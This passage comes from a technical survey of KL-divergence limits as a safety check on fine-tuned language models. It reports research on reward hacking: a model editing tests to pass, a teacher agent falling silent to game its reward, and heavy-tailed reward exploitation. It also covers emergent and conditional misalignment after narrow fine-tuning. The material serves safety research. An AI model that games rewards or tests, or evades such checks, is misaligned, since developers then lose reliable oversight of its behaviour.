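|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 33 | 47 | 4.68 points |
| 0.05 | 33 | 30 | 49 | 4.26 points |
| 0.10 | 27 | 35 | 50 | 3.80 points |
| 0.50 | 13 | 46 | 53 | 2.29 points |

The strongest penalty roughly halved the average change, while the weakest barely reduced it. Even the strongest left more change than reinforcement learning usually produced. The reinforcement learning runs also used a KL penalty, so this comparison cannot show how much of their advantage came from on-policy data.

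About half of the changes from ordinary fine-tuning were improvements, and the penalty reduced those too. We should expect this from a penalty on distance, because it limits good and bad changes alike. It keeps the model similar to the original, so it protects safety only as far as the original was safe.

### When the original is out of date

The usual objection to a fixed reference is that it becomes outdated as the model trains. In reasoning training, the growing penalty stalls progress after a few hundred steps, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), which is why ProRL resets its reference. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a related problem in DPO, where the loss depends on the log ratio between the model and the reference. As the model moves through easier and harder stages of training, these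 ratios become large and the gradients noisy. The paper's method checks the estimated divergence every 100 steps and replaces the reference with the current model if the divergence has passed a threshold. This threshold sets how far apart successive references are, but it doesn't limit the model's total distance from the original.

Verma's guide, which draws on runs Verma did on one or a few GPUs, takes the opposite view. It describes a failure, typically between steps 100 and 300, in which the reward keeps rising, divergence from the reference climbs without limit, and scores on a separate test fall as the model exploits the reward instead of getting better. Verma advises keeping the original as the reference and either raising β or stopping earlier, unless the algorithm was designed for a moving reference, because refreshing the reference changes what the divergence means and weakens its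 tie to the original's abilities. The summary at the end of the same chapter contradicts this advice by recommending a refresh about every 100 steps.

A stall may mean that the penalty is working, since training should stop once further reward requires more divergence than β allows. But this explanation is incomplete, because a fixed reference can also make the probability of the best responses fall sharply, and Ackermann and colleagues got better summaries from resets than from any weaker fixed penalty they tried.

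A better reply is that the training reference and the measurement standard can be different models. A developer can reset the reference for the training penalty every 200 steps, if that gives better results, and still reject any finished model that is too far from the original to be considered safe. Stalling and noisy gradients are training problems, so they are not reasons to stop measuring distance from the original.

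Sometimes, however, the original is a poor standard. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) describes a case from image generation. People usually sample from image models with guidance, a technique that makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. The unguided pretrained model is much weaker, so a strong penalty for moving away from it pulled training towards low-quality images. The paper instead uses the guided version as the reference. That reference is still fixed, but it is the model people wanted to preserve, just as a chat developer wants to preserve the safety-trained release.

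A model that has learned a great deal over several years may need a new reference. The developer can test the current model as thoroughly as the original and then measure later changes from it. Once the reference is reset, these tests have to guard against a gradual loss of safety. If each new reference only has to be about as safe as the one before, twenty replacements with a limit of 1 nat each are equivalent to a per-update limit of 1 nat, and small losses in safety can build up. The tests should therefore have fixed pass marks, such as refusing 99% of a given set of requests.

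### The price of new behaviour

Harmless changes can produce far more divergence than dangerous ones. If the original does something with probability s, any model that always does it has a divergence of at least log(1/s). Suppose a company wants every answer in its own document format, which the original would produce one time in a million. A model that always uses the format has a divergence of at least 13.8 nats. Raising compliance with a dangerous request from 1% to 50% can produce as little as 1.61 nats. A single limit high enough to allow the format would therefore also allow the loss of refusals.

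Length makes this worse. A slight change of style that costs 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 500 tokens.

Developers can partly avoid this problem by measuring where they want no change. The company could exempt its own document requests and set a strict limit on how much the model's responses to dangerous requests can change. This requires knowing in advance which behaviour should stay the same. It also fails if the new format applies to refusals, because a refusal in the new format counts as a large change even though it is just as safe.

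### Keeping and running the original

Direct measurement requires a copy of the original. A company that trained the whole chain of models can easily keep one, since a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual precision. To estimate KL(newer ‖ original), the company samples responses from the newer model and calculates their probability under both models. The original only has to score these responses, which is much faster than generating them. Penalizing this divergence during training takes more compute, because the original has to score responses throughout the run.

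Later owners in a public chain may have no original to run. As a partial substitute, the original's owner could publish a fixed set of its responses with their log probabilities. Anyone could then score those responses with a later model and average the differences in log probability, which estimates KL(original ‖ newer) without the original's weights. In *RL's Razor*, KL in this order predicted forgetting best. However, it is not very sensitive to behaviour the original almost never showed, such as complying with a dangerous request. KL(newer ‖ original) is sensitive to such behaviour, but it cannot be estimated from a saved file because nobody knows in advance what responses later models will give.

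A direct comparison also doesn't show how the model reached its current state, so checking only the latest version misses any change that later training has reversed. The remedy is to check every version before releasing it or using it to generate training data. Because each check uses the same original, an error in one does not carry over into the next, unlike a missing entry in a running total.

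The path a model took through fine-tuning can leave other traces in its weights. Elcock and colleagues found that some measures, such as sycophancy, moved away from the starting model early in supervised fine-tuning and then partly recovered, while the model's internal representations kept moving further away. Two models with similar outputs may therefore differ internally and respond differently to the next round of fine-tuning. No comparison of outputs would detect the internal difference, however one measures the change.

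### Human language as the standard

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, propose a standard that no company has to store and no amount of training makes obsolete. They are concerned with reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. People can monitor that working only if it remains readable, and some models have begun to use words in strange ways. Sullivan and Koller define language drift as

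the average over prompts of KL(human language ‖ model),

where "human language" means the probabilities with which people would write each piece of reasoning and each answer. The original model plays no part in the definition.

Training that rewards only the final answer provably allows unlimited drift, because the reward doesn't depend on the wording of the reasoning. Drift under supervised fine-tuning has a finite limit, because the examples come from a fixed distribution. Any cap on drift also provably lowers the highest reward a model can reach.

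The result about caps is less serious than it sounds. Suppose people get a problem right 70% of the time. A model that is right 99.9% of the time has a drift of at least 1.46 nats from its answers alone, and one that is right 99.9999% of the time has at least 3.53. The drift grows without limit as errors disappear, even if all the reasoning stays readable. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, and that their theorem does not establish how much a given cap would reduce reward in practice. KL(original ‖ newer) grows in the same way when training makes the original's mistakes extremely rare.

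Nobody can calculate the probabilities of human language, so the experiments measured readability instead. The researchers trained three small pretrained models on school mathematics, with five runs each of reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. Three other models tried to guess each final answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning. For Qwen, there was almost no difference, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Llama and Gemma models from separate reinforcement learning runs were also worse at reading one another's reasoning than models from separate supervised runs were, so each reinforcement learning run had apparently drifted in its own direction.

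Human language is a sensible standard for monitoring, because people need to be able to read the reasoning. It is a much worse safety standard than the original model, because people write threats, scams and instructions for weapons, and a model that matched human writing perfectly would too. A pretrained model is the closest thing to a model of human writing, and in Bach and colleagues' experiments the less safe fine-tunes were closer to the pretrained model.

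## What a divergence limit says about rare harmful behaviour

Developers who use any measure of change for safety assume that if a model has changed only a little, it does little new harm. This is roughly right for things the original model did often, but a divergence limit guarantees much less than one might expect about harm that the original almost never did.

### Average scores

Suppose a test gives each response a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. The average scores of two models cannot differ by more than their total variation distance, so by Pinsker's inequality

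change in average score ≤ √(K/2),

where K is the direct divergence on the test's prompts. A limit of 0.01 nats therefore keeps the average within 7 percentage points of the original's, and a limit of 0.1 nats keeps it within 22. From 2 nats upwards the bound says nothing.

The theorem in *TMS* has √(2K) instead, which is twice as large and sets no limit when K is 0.5 nats or more. Its proof allows the average to change by up to twice the total variation distance. That factor of two is necessary for a score from −1 to 1, but not for one from 0 to 1.

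If the original model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, a divergence limit that guarantees the new model still refuses at least 92% is useful. But if the original does something terrible once in a million responses, the same limit guarantees only that the new model does it less than 7.1% of the time, which is not very reassuring. A better bound has to account for how rare the behaviour was in the original.

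### One harmful event

Sort all responses into two classes, harmful and harmless. Let p₀ be the original's probability of a harmful response and p the new model's. The divergence between the two models, looking only at the class, is

kl(p‖p₀) = p · log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)).

Grouping responses into harmful and harmless classes cannot increase the divergence between the models. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, writes the full divergence as the sum of kl(p‖p₀), p times the divergence within the harmful class, and 1 − p times the divergence within the harmless class. The last two terms cannot be negative, so a limit of K nats on the full divergence implies kl(p‖p₀) ≤ K. The same holds over a set of prompts, with p and p₀ as each model's harmful share of all responses.

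No simple formula gives the largest p that satisfies this, but a binary search finds it quickly, as the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out. In the table, p₀ is one in a million.

| Direct limit | Largest p, newer model first | Harmful responses per million | Largest p, older model first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.16% | 1,570 | 1.0% |
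| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 11,900 | 9.5% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 95,100 | 63% |

These caps are far tighter than the ones from Pinsker's inequality, but they still allow an alarming increase in harmful responses. A service that answers 10 million prompts a day would get about ten harmful responses a day from the original model. A new model within 0.01 nats of the original could give up to 15,700. At that rate, a safety test that sampled 1,000 of the new model's responses would have a 21% chance of finding no harmful ones.

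The caps are loose because the divergence is an average of log ratios, and a harm that has become 1,570 times as likely (a log ratio of 7.4) still has a weight of only 0.16% in that average. Starting from a safer original helps little. At a limit of 0.1 nats, reducing p₀ from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the cap only from 1.2% to 0.68%.

Ordinary training can produce the worst case. A model reaches the cap when it shifts probability from the harmless class to the harmful one without changing the proportions within each class. Reward training with a KL penalty does exactly this if a faulty reward assigns 1 to harmful responses and 0 to the rest. With β at about 0.087, the optimal model has a divergence of 1 nat and responds harmfully 9.5% of the time.

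A developer can sometimes learn more from β than from the divergence. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, the exact optimum cannot multiply any response's probability by more than exp(1/β). With β = 1, a harmful response with a one-in-a-million probability stays below three in a million. With β = 0.1, or after ten rounds at β = 1 with the reference model reset each round, its probability can reach 2.2%. Real training may not reach the optimum, though.

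All of these figures are upper limits and don't predict how much harmful behaviour will change. In most fine-tuning, the divergence comes from changes in format and subject matter, and a model can move ten nats without becoming any more dangerous. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives an example from training with an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. It proves that a KL penalty to a fixed reference limits how much the rate of such answers can change. If the checker accepts 60% of responses at the start and β = 1, the divergence cannot exceed 0.4 nats, and the rate can rise by at most 45 percentage points. But the penalty doesn't influence whether the rate rises or falls, because its formula doesn't depend on which accepted answers are wrong. Reliably lowering the rate requires outside information, such as people auditing a sample of the answers.

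### When the older model comes first

The last column of the table is for a limit K on KL(older‖newer). For a very rare harm, this caps the newer model's probability at about 1 − exp(−K), whatever the original probability was. The cap follows from applying a lemma in *Lower bounds for Bayesian CVaR in interactive problems with local differential privacy* (2026) to the harmless class. Harmful responses that the original never gave add nothing to this divergence, which rises only because harmless responses become slightly less likely. A limit of 0.1 nats would let a model go from never doing something to doing it 9.5% of the time.

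The older-first order also limits how far fine-tuning can reduce existing harmful behaviour. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) shows that a model within a finite KL(older‖newer) of a flawed reference cannot completely stop producing the reference's bad outputs. If the original does harm 10% of the time, a limit of 0.1 nats in this order means the new model must still do so at least 1.7% of the time. With the newer model first, the harm can be removed completely at a divergence of 0.105 nats. Newer-first is therefore the better order for safety against rare harms in both respects, although older-first predicted forgetting slightly better in *RL's Razor*.

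### Closeness to a model that only predicts

So far we have assumed that the original model is trustworthy. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider an original that only predicts what a trustworthy person would do. Their original is a pretrained model that has learned to imitate people, and they worry about an agent that maximises a flawed reward while staying close to this model.

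KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so an agent can stay close to a well-trained imitator and still be far from the people it imitates. Suppose people never take some action, but the imitator, because of its uncertainty, gives it a probability of 0.5%. By the measure used in pretraining, this is a good result, since KL(people‖imitator) is only 0.005 nats. If an agent is identical to the imitator, KL(agent‖imitator) is zero, but KL(agent‖people) is infinite.

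Their main theorem makes the gap worse. It assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator, which is a weighted mixture of every computable model of how people might behave, with more weight on shorter programs. For any program in this mixture, there is a twin that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then pursues the reward. If the twin needs Δ extra bits of code, its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the program it copies. Past data can't separate the two, because they have made the same predictions. So when the new event comes, the imitator gives the reward-seeking policy a probability of at least 2^(−Δ), and an agent can adopt that policy while diverging from the imitator by at most 0.69Δ nats. With Δ = 20, the probability is at least about one in a million and the divergence is at most 13.9 nats.

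The KL divergence needed to reach near-maximal reward does not depend on how safe the people were or how long the agent keeps acting. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly. They conclude that if near-maximal reward is dangerous, as they think it often is when the reward is flawed, a KL limit has to be fairly tight to prevent it.

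It is hard to say how tight the budget must be, because nobody has calculated Δ for a realistic case. Δ includes the code for searching through policies and for describing the reward and the event. If that code took 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats, and a budget of 10 or 20 nats might be adequate. But over a lifetime of a million tokens, 693 nats is only about 0.0007 nats per token, so a per-token budget that looks strict could easily allow that much in total.

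Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the pretrained language model Mixtral-8x7B. One copy played a student, and an agent trained from the same model played a teacher, which was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. A hard limit kept the agent's divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation of 256 tokens. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the original model's conversations to the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

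Most of the agent's divergence from Mixtral came in the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several silences, Mixtral also predicted more of them, so staying silent added little divergence. A 10-nat limit allows an agent to always do something that the original model would do with a probability of one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teaching conversation in 22,000 is this silent. When they made conversations longer without raising the limit, silence became no rarer under 10 nats and more common under 20. They advise developers to limit the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

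The experiment supports the part of the argument about simple behaviours that add little divergence. It does not test whether policies that maximise reward are usually simple, and the behaviour it observed, silence, is far less harmful than a catastrophe. The theory also deals with original models that purely imitate. A safety-trained original may give bad behaviour in new situations a much lower probability, but the theorem does not establish how much lower.

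They propose keeping the KL limit but changing the reference to a "pessimistic" imitator. This imitator considers all the plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. The leftover probability goes to asking a human for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, limiting divergence from this imitator is at least as strict as limiting divergence from the people themselves. There is no practical way yet to build such an imitator for a large language model. Switching from KL to total variation would not be an improvement, because they prove that under a total variation limit only the actions that maximise the flawed reward gain probability, even with a perfect reference.

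### Rewards with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion even when the original model is perfectly good. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. The paper treats the reward as true quality plus an error, and assumes that the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, meaning the probability of a reward above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Then for any reward target, however high, and any divergence limit, however small, some model meets both. If true quality is not heavy-tailed, that model may have no higher true quality than the original.

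A fine-tuned model can raise its average reward while staying close to the original by making a few vastly overrated responses slightly more likely. Suppose the original gets a reward above t with probability 1/t³, so that rewards above 1,000 turn up once in a billion responses. Raising that probability to 1% adds at least 10 to the average reward and produces a divergence of 0.15 nats. Still higher rewards allow the same gain with less divergence. Rewards above a million have a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and raising that to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the reward had a light tail such as exp(−t), raising the probability of rewards above 1,000 to 1% would produce a divergence of 9.9 nats.

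Kwa and colleagues note several limits to their argument. Such models exist, but training may not find them. A bounded reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, rules them out. And if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper bound, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using tens of thousands of random and model-written texts, and mostly found roughly normal distributions. They searched for adversarial texts too, but found none worth exploiting. Using the best one 1% of the time would have required 13 nats of divergence and raised the average reward by about 0.02.

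In a later paper, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the theory but replace KL with a higher-order Rényi divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more heavily. They prove that the gain in reward is then finite for a broad class of heavy tails, though this class excludes power laws like the 1/t³ in the example. To test this, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a small reward model's scores and used a stronger reward model as the judge. They had to create the heavy tails by raising the scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. With a KL penalty, the judge's score rose, then collapsed as the model moved away from its reference, while the training reward mostly kept climbing. With higher-order Rényi penalties, the two scores stayed closer together.

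The stricter measure also helps with single harmful events. A bound in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) implies that a limit of 1 nat on the Rényi divergence of order 2 keeps the probability of a harm that starts at one in a million below 0.13%, compared with 9.5% for the same limit on KL divergence. A limit of 1 nat on the maximum log ratio would keep it below three in a million, but ordinary fine-tuning can rarely meet that limit.

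For safety, the theorem is probably more worrying when applied to harm instead of reward. The guarantee for average scores needs a score with a maximum. If the harm from a single response is heavy-tailed and has no practical maximum, no KL limit, however small, bounds the average harm.

### Sentences and plans

In online discussions of AI alignment, some people argue that KL penalties constrain a model's sentences more than its plans. They say the penalty prevents gibberish but still allows pages of fluent prose that lead up to blatant reward hacking.

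By definition, the divergence of a whole response covers everything in it, including any plan it carries out. If a fine-tuned model always follows a plan that the original follows in one response in a million, it diverges from the original by at least 13.8 nats, however natural each sentence sounds. The same minimum applies to always using an equally rare format.

The argument has considerable merit as a description of what happens in practice. KL divergence depends on how unlikely a behaviour was under the original model, regardless of how much harm it does. A coding model that already cheats by editing the tests in one attempt out of five can therefore start cheating every time with less divergence than a harmless change of style might produce. A plan also adds most of its divergence when the model commits to it, as the silent teacher did, because the original will then predict the remaining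 steps. Even the 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million plan average 0.0014 per token over a 10,000-token response, which a developer watching the per-token average would never notice.

Some researchers have therefore proposed comparing the situations that two models bring about instead of the actions they take. This is closer to what people care about, but Kwa and colleagues note that the weakness they found in KL divergence also applies to this comparison.

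### Which count carries a guarantee

The bound for a single event needs the direct divergence. If a developer knows only that each update stayed within 0.01 nats, the bound still applies to each update in turn, with the worst case after one update as the starting point for the next. For a harm that begins at one in a million, this gives:

| Updates of 0.01 nats | Path sum | Largest p |
|---|---|---|
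| 1 | 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 8.7% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 36% |
| 20 | 0.20 | 96% |

A per-update limit therefore guarantees something only if the number of updates is also capped, and after 23 updates it guarantees nothing. A limit on the path sum of KL divergences gives no guarantee unless the number of updates is also fixed, since 1,000 small updates could raise the rate of harmful behaviour to 36% with a sum below 0.001 nats. Sums of total variation distances or maximum log ratios give valid bounds, but they are different measures and have their own problems.

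A direct limit of 0.1 nats keeps the same one-in-a-million harm at or below 1.2% after any number of updates. Of the three ways to count KL divergence, only this one gives a guarantee by itself, but it is still a poor tool for very rare harms. Keeping the harm below one in 100,000 would require a limit of 0.000014 nats. When Bach and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models on harmless examples, the smallest divergence they reported from the safety-trained model was 0.06 nats, over 4,000 times that limit.

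## Which prompts and samples the divergence is measured on

A divergence limit applies only to the prompts on which the developer measures it. Suppose 1% of a test set consists of dangerous requests. The original model complies with them 0.67% of the time and the fine-tuned model always complies, while the two models behave identically on everything else. The divergence is log(1/0.0067), or 5 nats, on the dangerous requests and zero on the rest, so the average is

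0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.05 nats.

A developer who tested only dangerous requests would report 5 nats, and one who tested only ordinary requests would report zero. Both figures, like the one from the mixed set, are correct for the prompts they were measured on. Even with the mixed set, a random sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no dangerous requests, which would make the estimate zero.

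### Different kinds of prompts

The differences can be just as large in practice. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) sampled responses from reasoning models and estimated each model's divergence from an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They used questions about the news, moral judgements, and prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. The "chat training" column compares the chat model with its pretrained version.

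| Prompts | Chat training | Reinforcement learning | Distillation | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions | 13.35 | 8.47 | 12.27 | 294.32 |
| Moral judgements | 8.59 | 19.28 | 26.59 | 409.57 |
| Moral judgements, with jailbreak | 9.50 | 22.57 | 31.81 | 430.43 |
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 23.38 | 345.65 | 357.40 | 474.24 |
| Toxicity, told to be toxic | 18.93 | 345.14 | 352.31 | 473.65 |
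| Toxicity, told not to be | 16.86 | 324.93 | 330.12 | 465.22 |

For the reinforcement learning model, the divergence was 41 times as large on the neutral toxicity prompts as on the news questions. The ranking of training methods also depends on the prompts. Chat training produced a larger divergence than reinforcement learning or distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) on news questions, but a smaller one on the other prompts.

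Kini and colleagues also tested behaviour, averaging over several models for each training method:

| Behaviour under neutral instructions | Chat models | Reinforcement learning | Distillation | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | 17.7% | 31.4% | 20.3% | 41.9% |
| Correct moral judgements | 59.1% | 53.3% | 52.5% | 25.7% |
| Refusals to judge | 0.5% | 15.8% | 32.0% | 82.7% |

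Supervised fine-tuning had the largest divergence on every kind of prompt and the worst results in this table, which fits the conclusion of Kini and colleagues that larger divergences often go with larger losses of trustworthiness. The other two methods fit it less well. Distillation diverged slightly more than reinforcement learning on toxicity prompts, but its toxicity score rose by only 2.6 points, compared with 13.7 for reinforcement learning. A small divergence could also accompany a loss of trustworthiness. On news questions, the distilled model diverged by only 12 nats, yet distilled models declined 8% of questions about events after their training data ended, while the chat models declined 25%. A divergence threshold that is safe for one kind of prompt may therefore be useless for another. This evidence is limited because the divergences come from one small model per training method.

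### Length and averaging

Some of these divergences are very large partly because reasoning models produce long outputs. At 0.1 nats per token, 3,000 tokens of reasoning add 300 nats, whether or not the answer changes. Kini and colleagues scored behaviour only on the final answers, so much of the divergence may come from text they did not score.

Dividing the divergence by length helps, but it can be done in more than one way. Suppose a refusal of 20 tokens and an essay of 2,000 tokens each have a divergence of 4 nats.

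| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average over whole responses | 4 nats |
| Divide each response by its own length, then average | 0.101 nats per token |
| Divide the total divergence by the total number of tokens | 0.004 nats per token |

If an essay has a hundred times as many tokens as a refusal, pooling the tokens gives it a hundred times the weight, which is a poor choice if the developer wants to protect refusals. *SAFE-DRIFT* tests a KL penalty that averages the per-token divergence within each response separately, but it pools the tokens in its final measurements.

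The measured divergence also depends on the text used to compare the models. Token divergences add up to the divergence of whole responses only if the text comes from the model named first in the KL. If a developer instead uses a stored file of refusals, both models will probably continue in much the same way after the words "I'm sorry", even if one of them now rarely starts with those words.

### Changes at a few tokens

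Reinforcement learning seems to concentrate its changes at a small share of token positions. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained models wrote solutions to competition problems, and the team measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their next-token probabilities and the pretrained model's at every position. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for a recipe called DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and at more than 98% for a more conservative recipe, SimpleRL. The largest changes tended to come near the start of a response. Supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities at many more positions, throughout the response.

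The few changed positions strongly affect accuracy. When the pretrained model wrote the solutions but the team substituted a small share of tokens from the trained model, accuracy rose towards the trained model's level. A similarly small number of substitutions in the other direction lowered the trained model's accuracy to the pretrained level.

Averaging divergence over tokens hides whether the change is concentrated in a few of them. If 2% of tokens have a divergence of 0.5 nats and the rest have none, the average is 0.01, the same as if every token had a divergence of 0.01. An even change could be a slight shift in style, while a concentrated one could decide which answer the model gives. For example, if a model goes from complying with 1% of dangerous requests to complying with half, that change in compliance amounts to a divergence of 1.61 nats, nearly all of which may come from the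 opening words. Averaged over a 200-token response, this is 0.008 nats per token.

The team's measure would be poor at detecting rare harms. Jensen-Shannon divergence cannot exceed 0.69 at any position, and the main analysis left out unlikely tokens. If a harmful token's probability rose from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the measure would barely change. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) uses a more targeted KL penalty that concentrates on safety-related tokens.

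### Predicted and realised divergence

SAFE-DRIFT tries to predict, before training, how much a set of examples will change a model on other prompts. It selects training examples with a low Fisher cost, ΔᵀFΔ, which is twice the quadratic approximation to the KL divergence on a set of reference prompts. After training, it measures the actual KL divergence on held-out reference prompts, with the older model as the first argument.

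The predictions worked well in one experiment, which trained on medical questions and used questions about bias and truthfulness as the reference. Across runs with different settings, the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual divergence was 0.967. The correlation was 0.670 when the training data was emotional-support conversations and the reference was school mathematics.

They were less reliable for comparing ways of choosing the training data. These are the results for OLMo-2-7B, trained on code with questions about stereotypes as the reference:

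| Training examples | Predicted Fisher cost | Realised KL |
|---|---|---|
| 15%, chosen by SAFE-DRIFT | 0.00000009 | 0.0127 |
| 15%, chosen by LESS | 0.0000019 | 0.0098 |
| 15%, chosen at random | 0.0000010 | 0.0106 |
| All | 0.0000011 | 0.0209 |

LESS picks the examples whose gradients best match the target task. Its predicted cost was about 21 times SAFE-DRIFT's, but its realised divergence was lower. Training on all the examples had nearly the same predicted cost as training on a random 15%, but twice the realised divergence. SAFE-DRIFT had the lowest predicted cost on all five models but the lowest realised divergence on only two, one of them a tie.

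The prediction uses F at the starting model and only a few hundred directions in the weights, while real training takes many steps and can move the weights in other directions. The predicted values are also far too small to read as nats. A developer can use them to shortlist training data but still has to measure the finished model. According to the paper, even that measurement may understate the true drift if the reference prompts leave out some behaviour.

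### Emergent misalignment

Prompts with no obvious connection to the training data are the easiest to leave out. In emergent misalignment, narrow training changes how a model behaves on unrelated prompts. In the best-known case, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to ordinary questions after researchers fine-tuned it to write insecure code. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that reinforcement learning can also cause emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes it from a mere loss of refusals.

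A large change on a few prompts can have little effect on the average divergence. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. If the original model's true rate was 0.1%, the divergence on the questions tested must be at least 2.1 nats. But if such questions make up 0.1% of a developer's test prompts, they may add as little as 0.002 nats to the average.

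Researchers disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports it across three model families, in models as small as half a billion parameters, and after training only a very small add-on to the weights. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared after the models had learned the task, and stopping training early usually avoided it while keeping over 90% of task performance. Some of the disagreement may come from scoring, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the measured rate for the same outputs changes substantially with the judge or threshold used.

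The effect also varies across prompts. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that it spreads more readily between similar tasks than between similar subjects. For example, a model trained on bad tutoring also misbehaves as a tutor in other subjects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could use a model's internal activations from before the narrow training to predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterward. A developer might use such predictions to choose test prompts.

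Some misalignment appears only when a prompt resembles the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was good chat responses. At most 0.4% of answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3% when the instructions asked for the answer as a Python string.

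Dubiński and colleagues also tested fine-tuning a model on insecure code and then on good chat responses. Even after 10,000 good examples, the model could pass the standard questions and still give misaligned answers to prompts with coding cues. They measured behaviour rather than divergence, but measuring divergence from the original model on the standard questions would probably have made the repair look more complete than it was.

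### Penalties on training prompts and on other prompts

A KL penalty can reduce emergent misalignment even when the divergence is measured only on the training prompts. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B separately on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. With legal advice, penalising divergence from the original model reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 25.3% to 2.2%. With the other three datasets, the penalty reduced misaligned answers by a similar proportion, 90–92%.

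The penalty also blocked some harmless learning. When the model had to learn arithmetic with swapped symbol meanings, it got 30–38% of the harder problems right without the penalty and at most 1% with it. The penalty did no harm when the model learned to answer questions in Faroese, so it is unclear how much it would hinder learning on realistic tasks, and most of these results come from single runs. Mixing in 5% of carefully selected safe examples prevented slightly more misalignment than the penalty did in all four cases and did not block the arithmetic.

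A more serious problem for a chain of updates is that the protection may not last. Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work in which the misalignment spread after a little further training without the penalty.

A developer can instead apply the penalty only to prompts where nothing should change. SAFE-DRIFT tested this in its medical experiment by taking two rival methods of choosing data and adding a penalty on the reference prompts to both.

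| Method | Medical score | Bias and truthfulness score | Realised KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic, with penalty | +2.99 | +0.89 | 1.53 |
| LESS, with penalty | +2.08 | +0.73 | 1.97 |
| SAFE-DRIFT, no penalty | +3.36 | −3.50 | 4.00 |

The penalty kept the reference scores at about their original level, and the differences in medical score were within the noise. In the emotional-support experiment, the tuning procedure set the penalty to zero because training improved the reference scores without it. Both experiments tested new prompts from the same benchmarks that supplied the reference prompts, so they don't show whether the penalty would protect scores on unrelated prompts.

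*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a model to refuse disguised harmful requests and adds a "benign anchor", a penalty for changing its responses to ordinary prompts. The penalty compares the model with a copy frozen during each iteration, so it works like a per-update limit. *Two to Tango* (2026) can use the divergence from the original on safety-sensitive prompts to decide which training examples are safe. This method works only after some training, because the divergence has zero gradient at the original model.

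### Estimating the divergence from samples

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, study two common formulas for estimating KL(newer ‖ original) from the newer model's responses. With r as the original's probability for a sampled response divided by the newer model's, they are

K1 = −log r

K3 = r − 1 − log r.

In practice, developers usually apply them token by token and add up the results.

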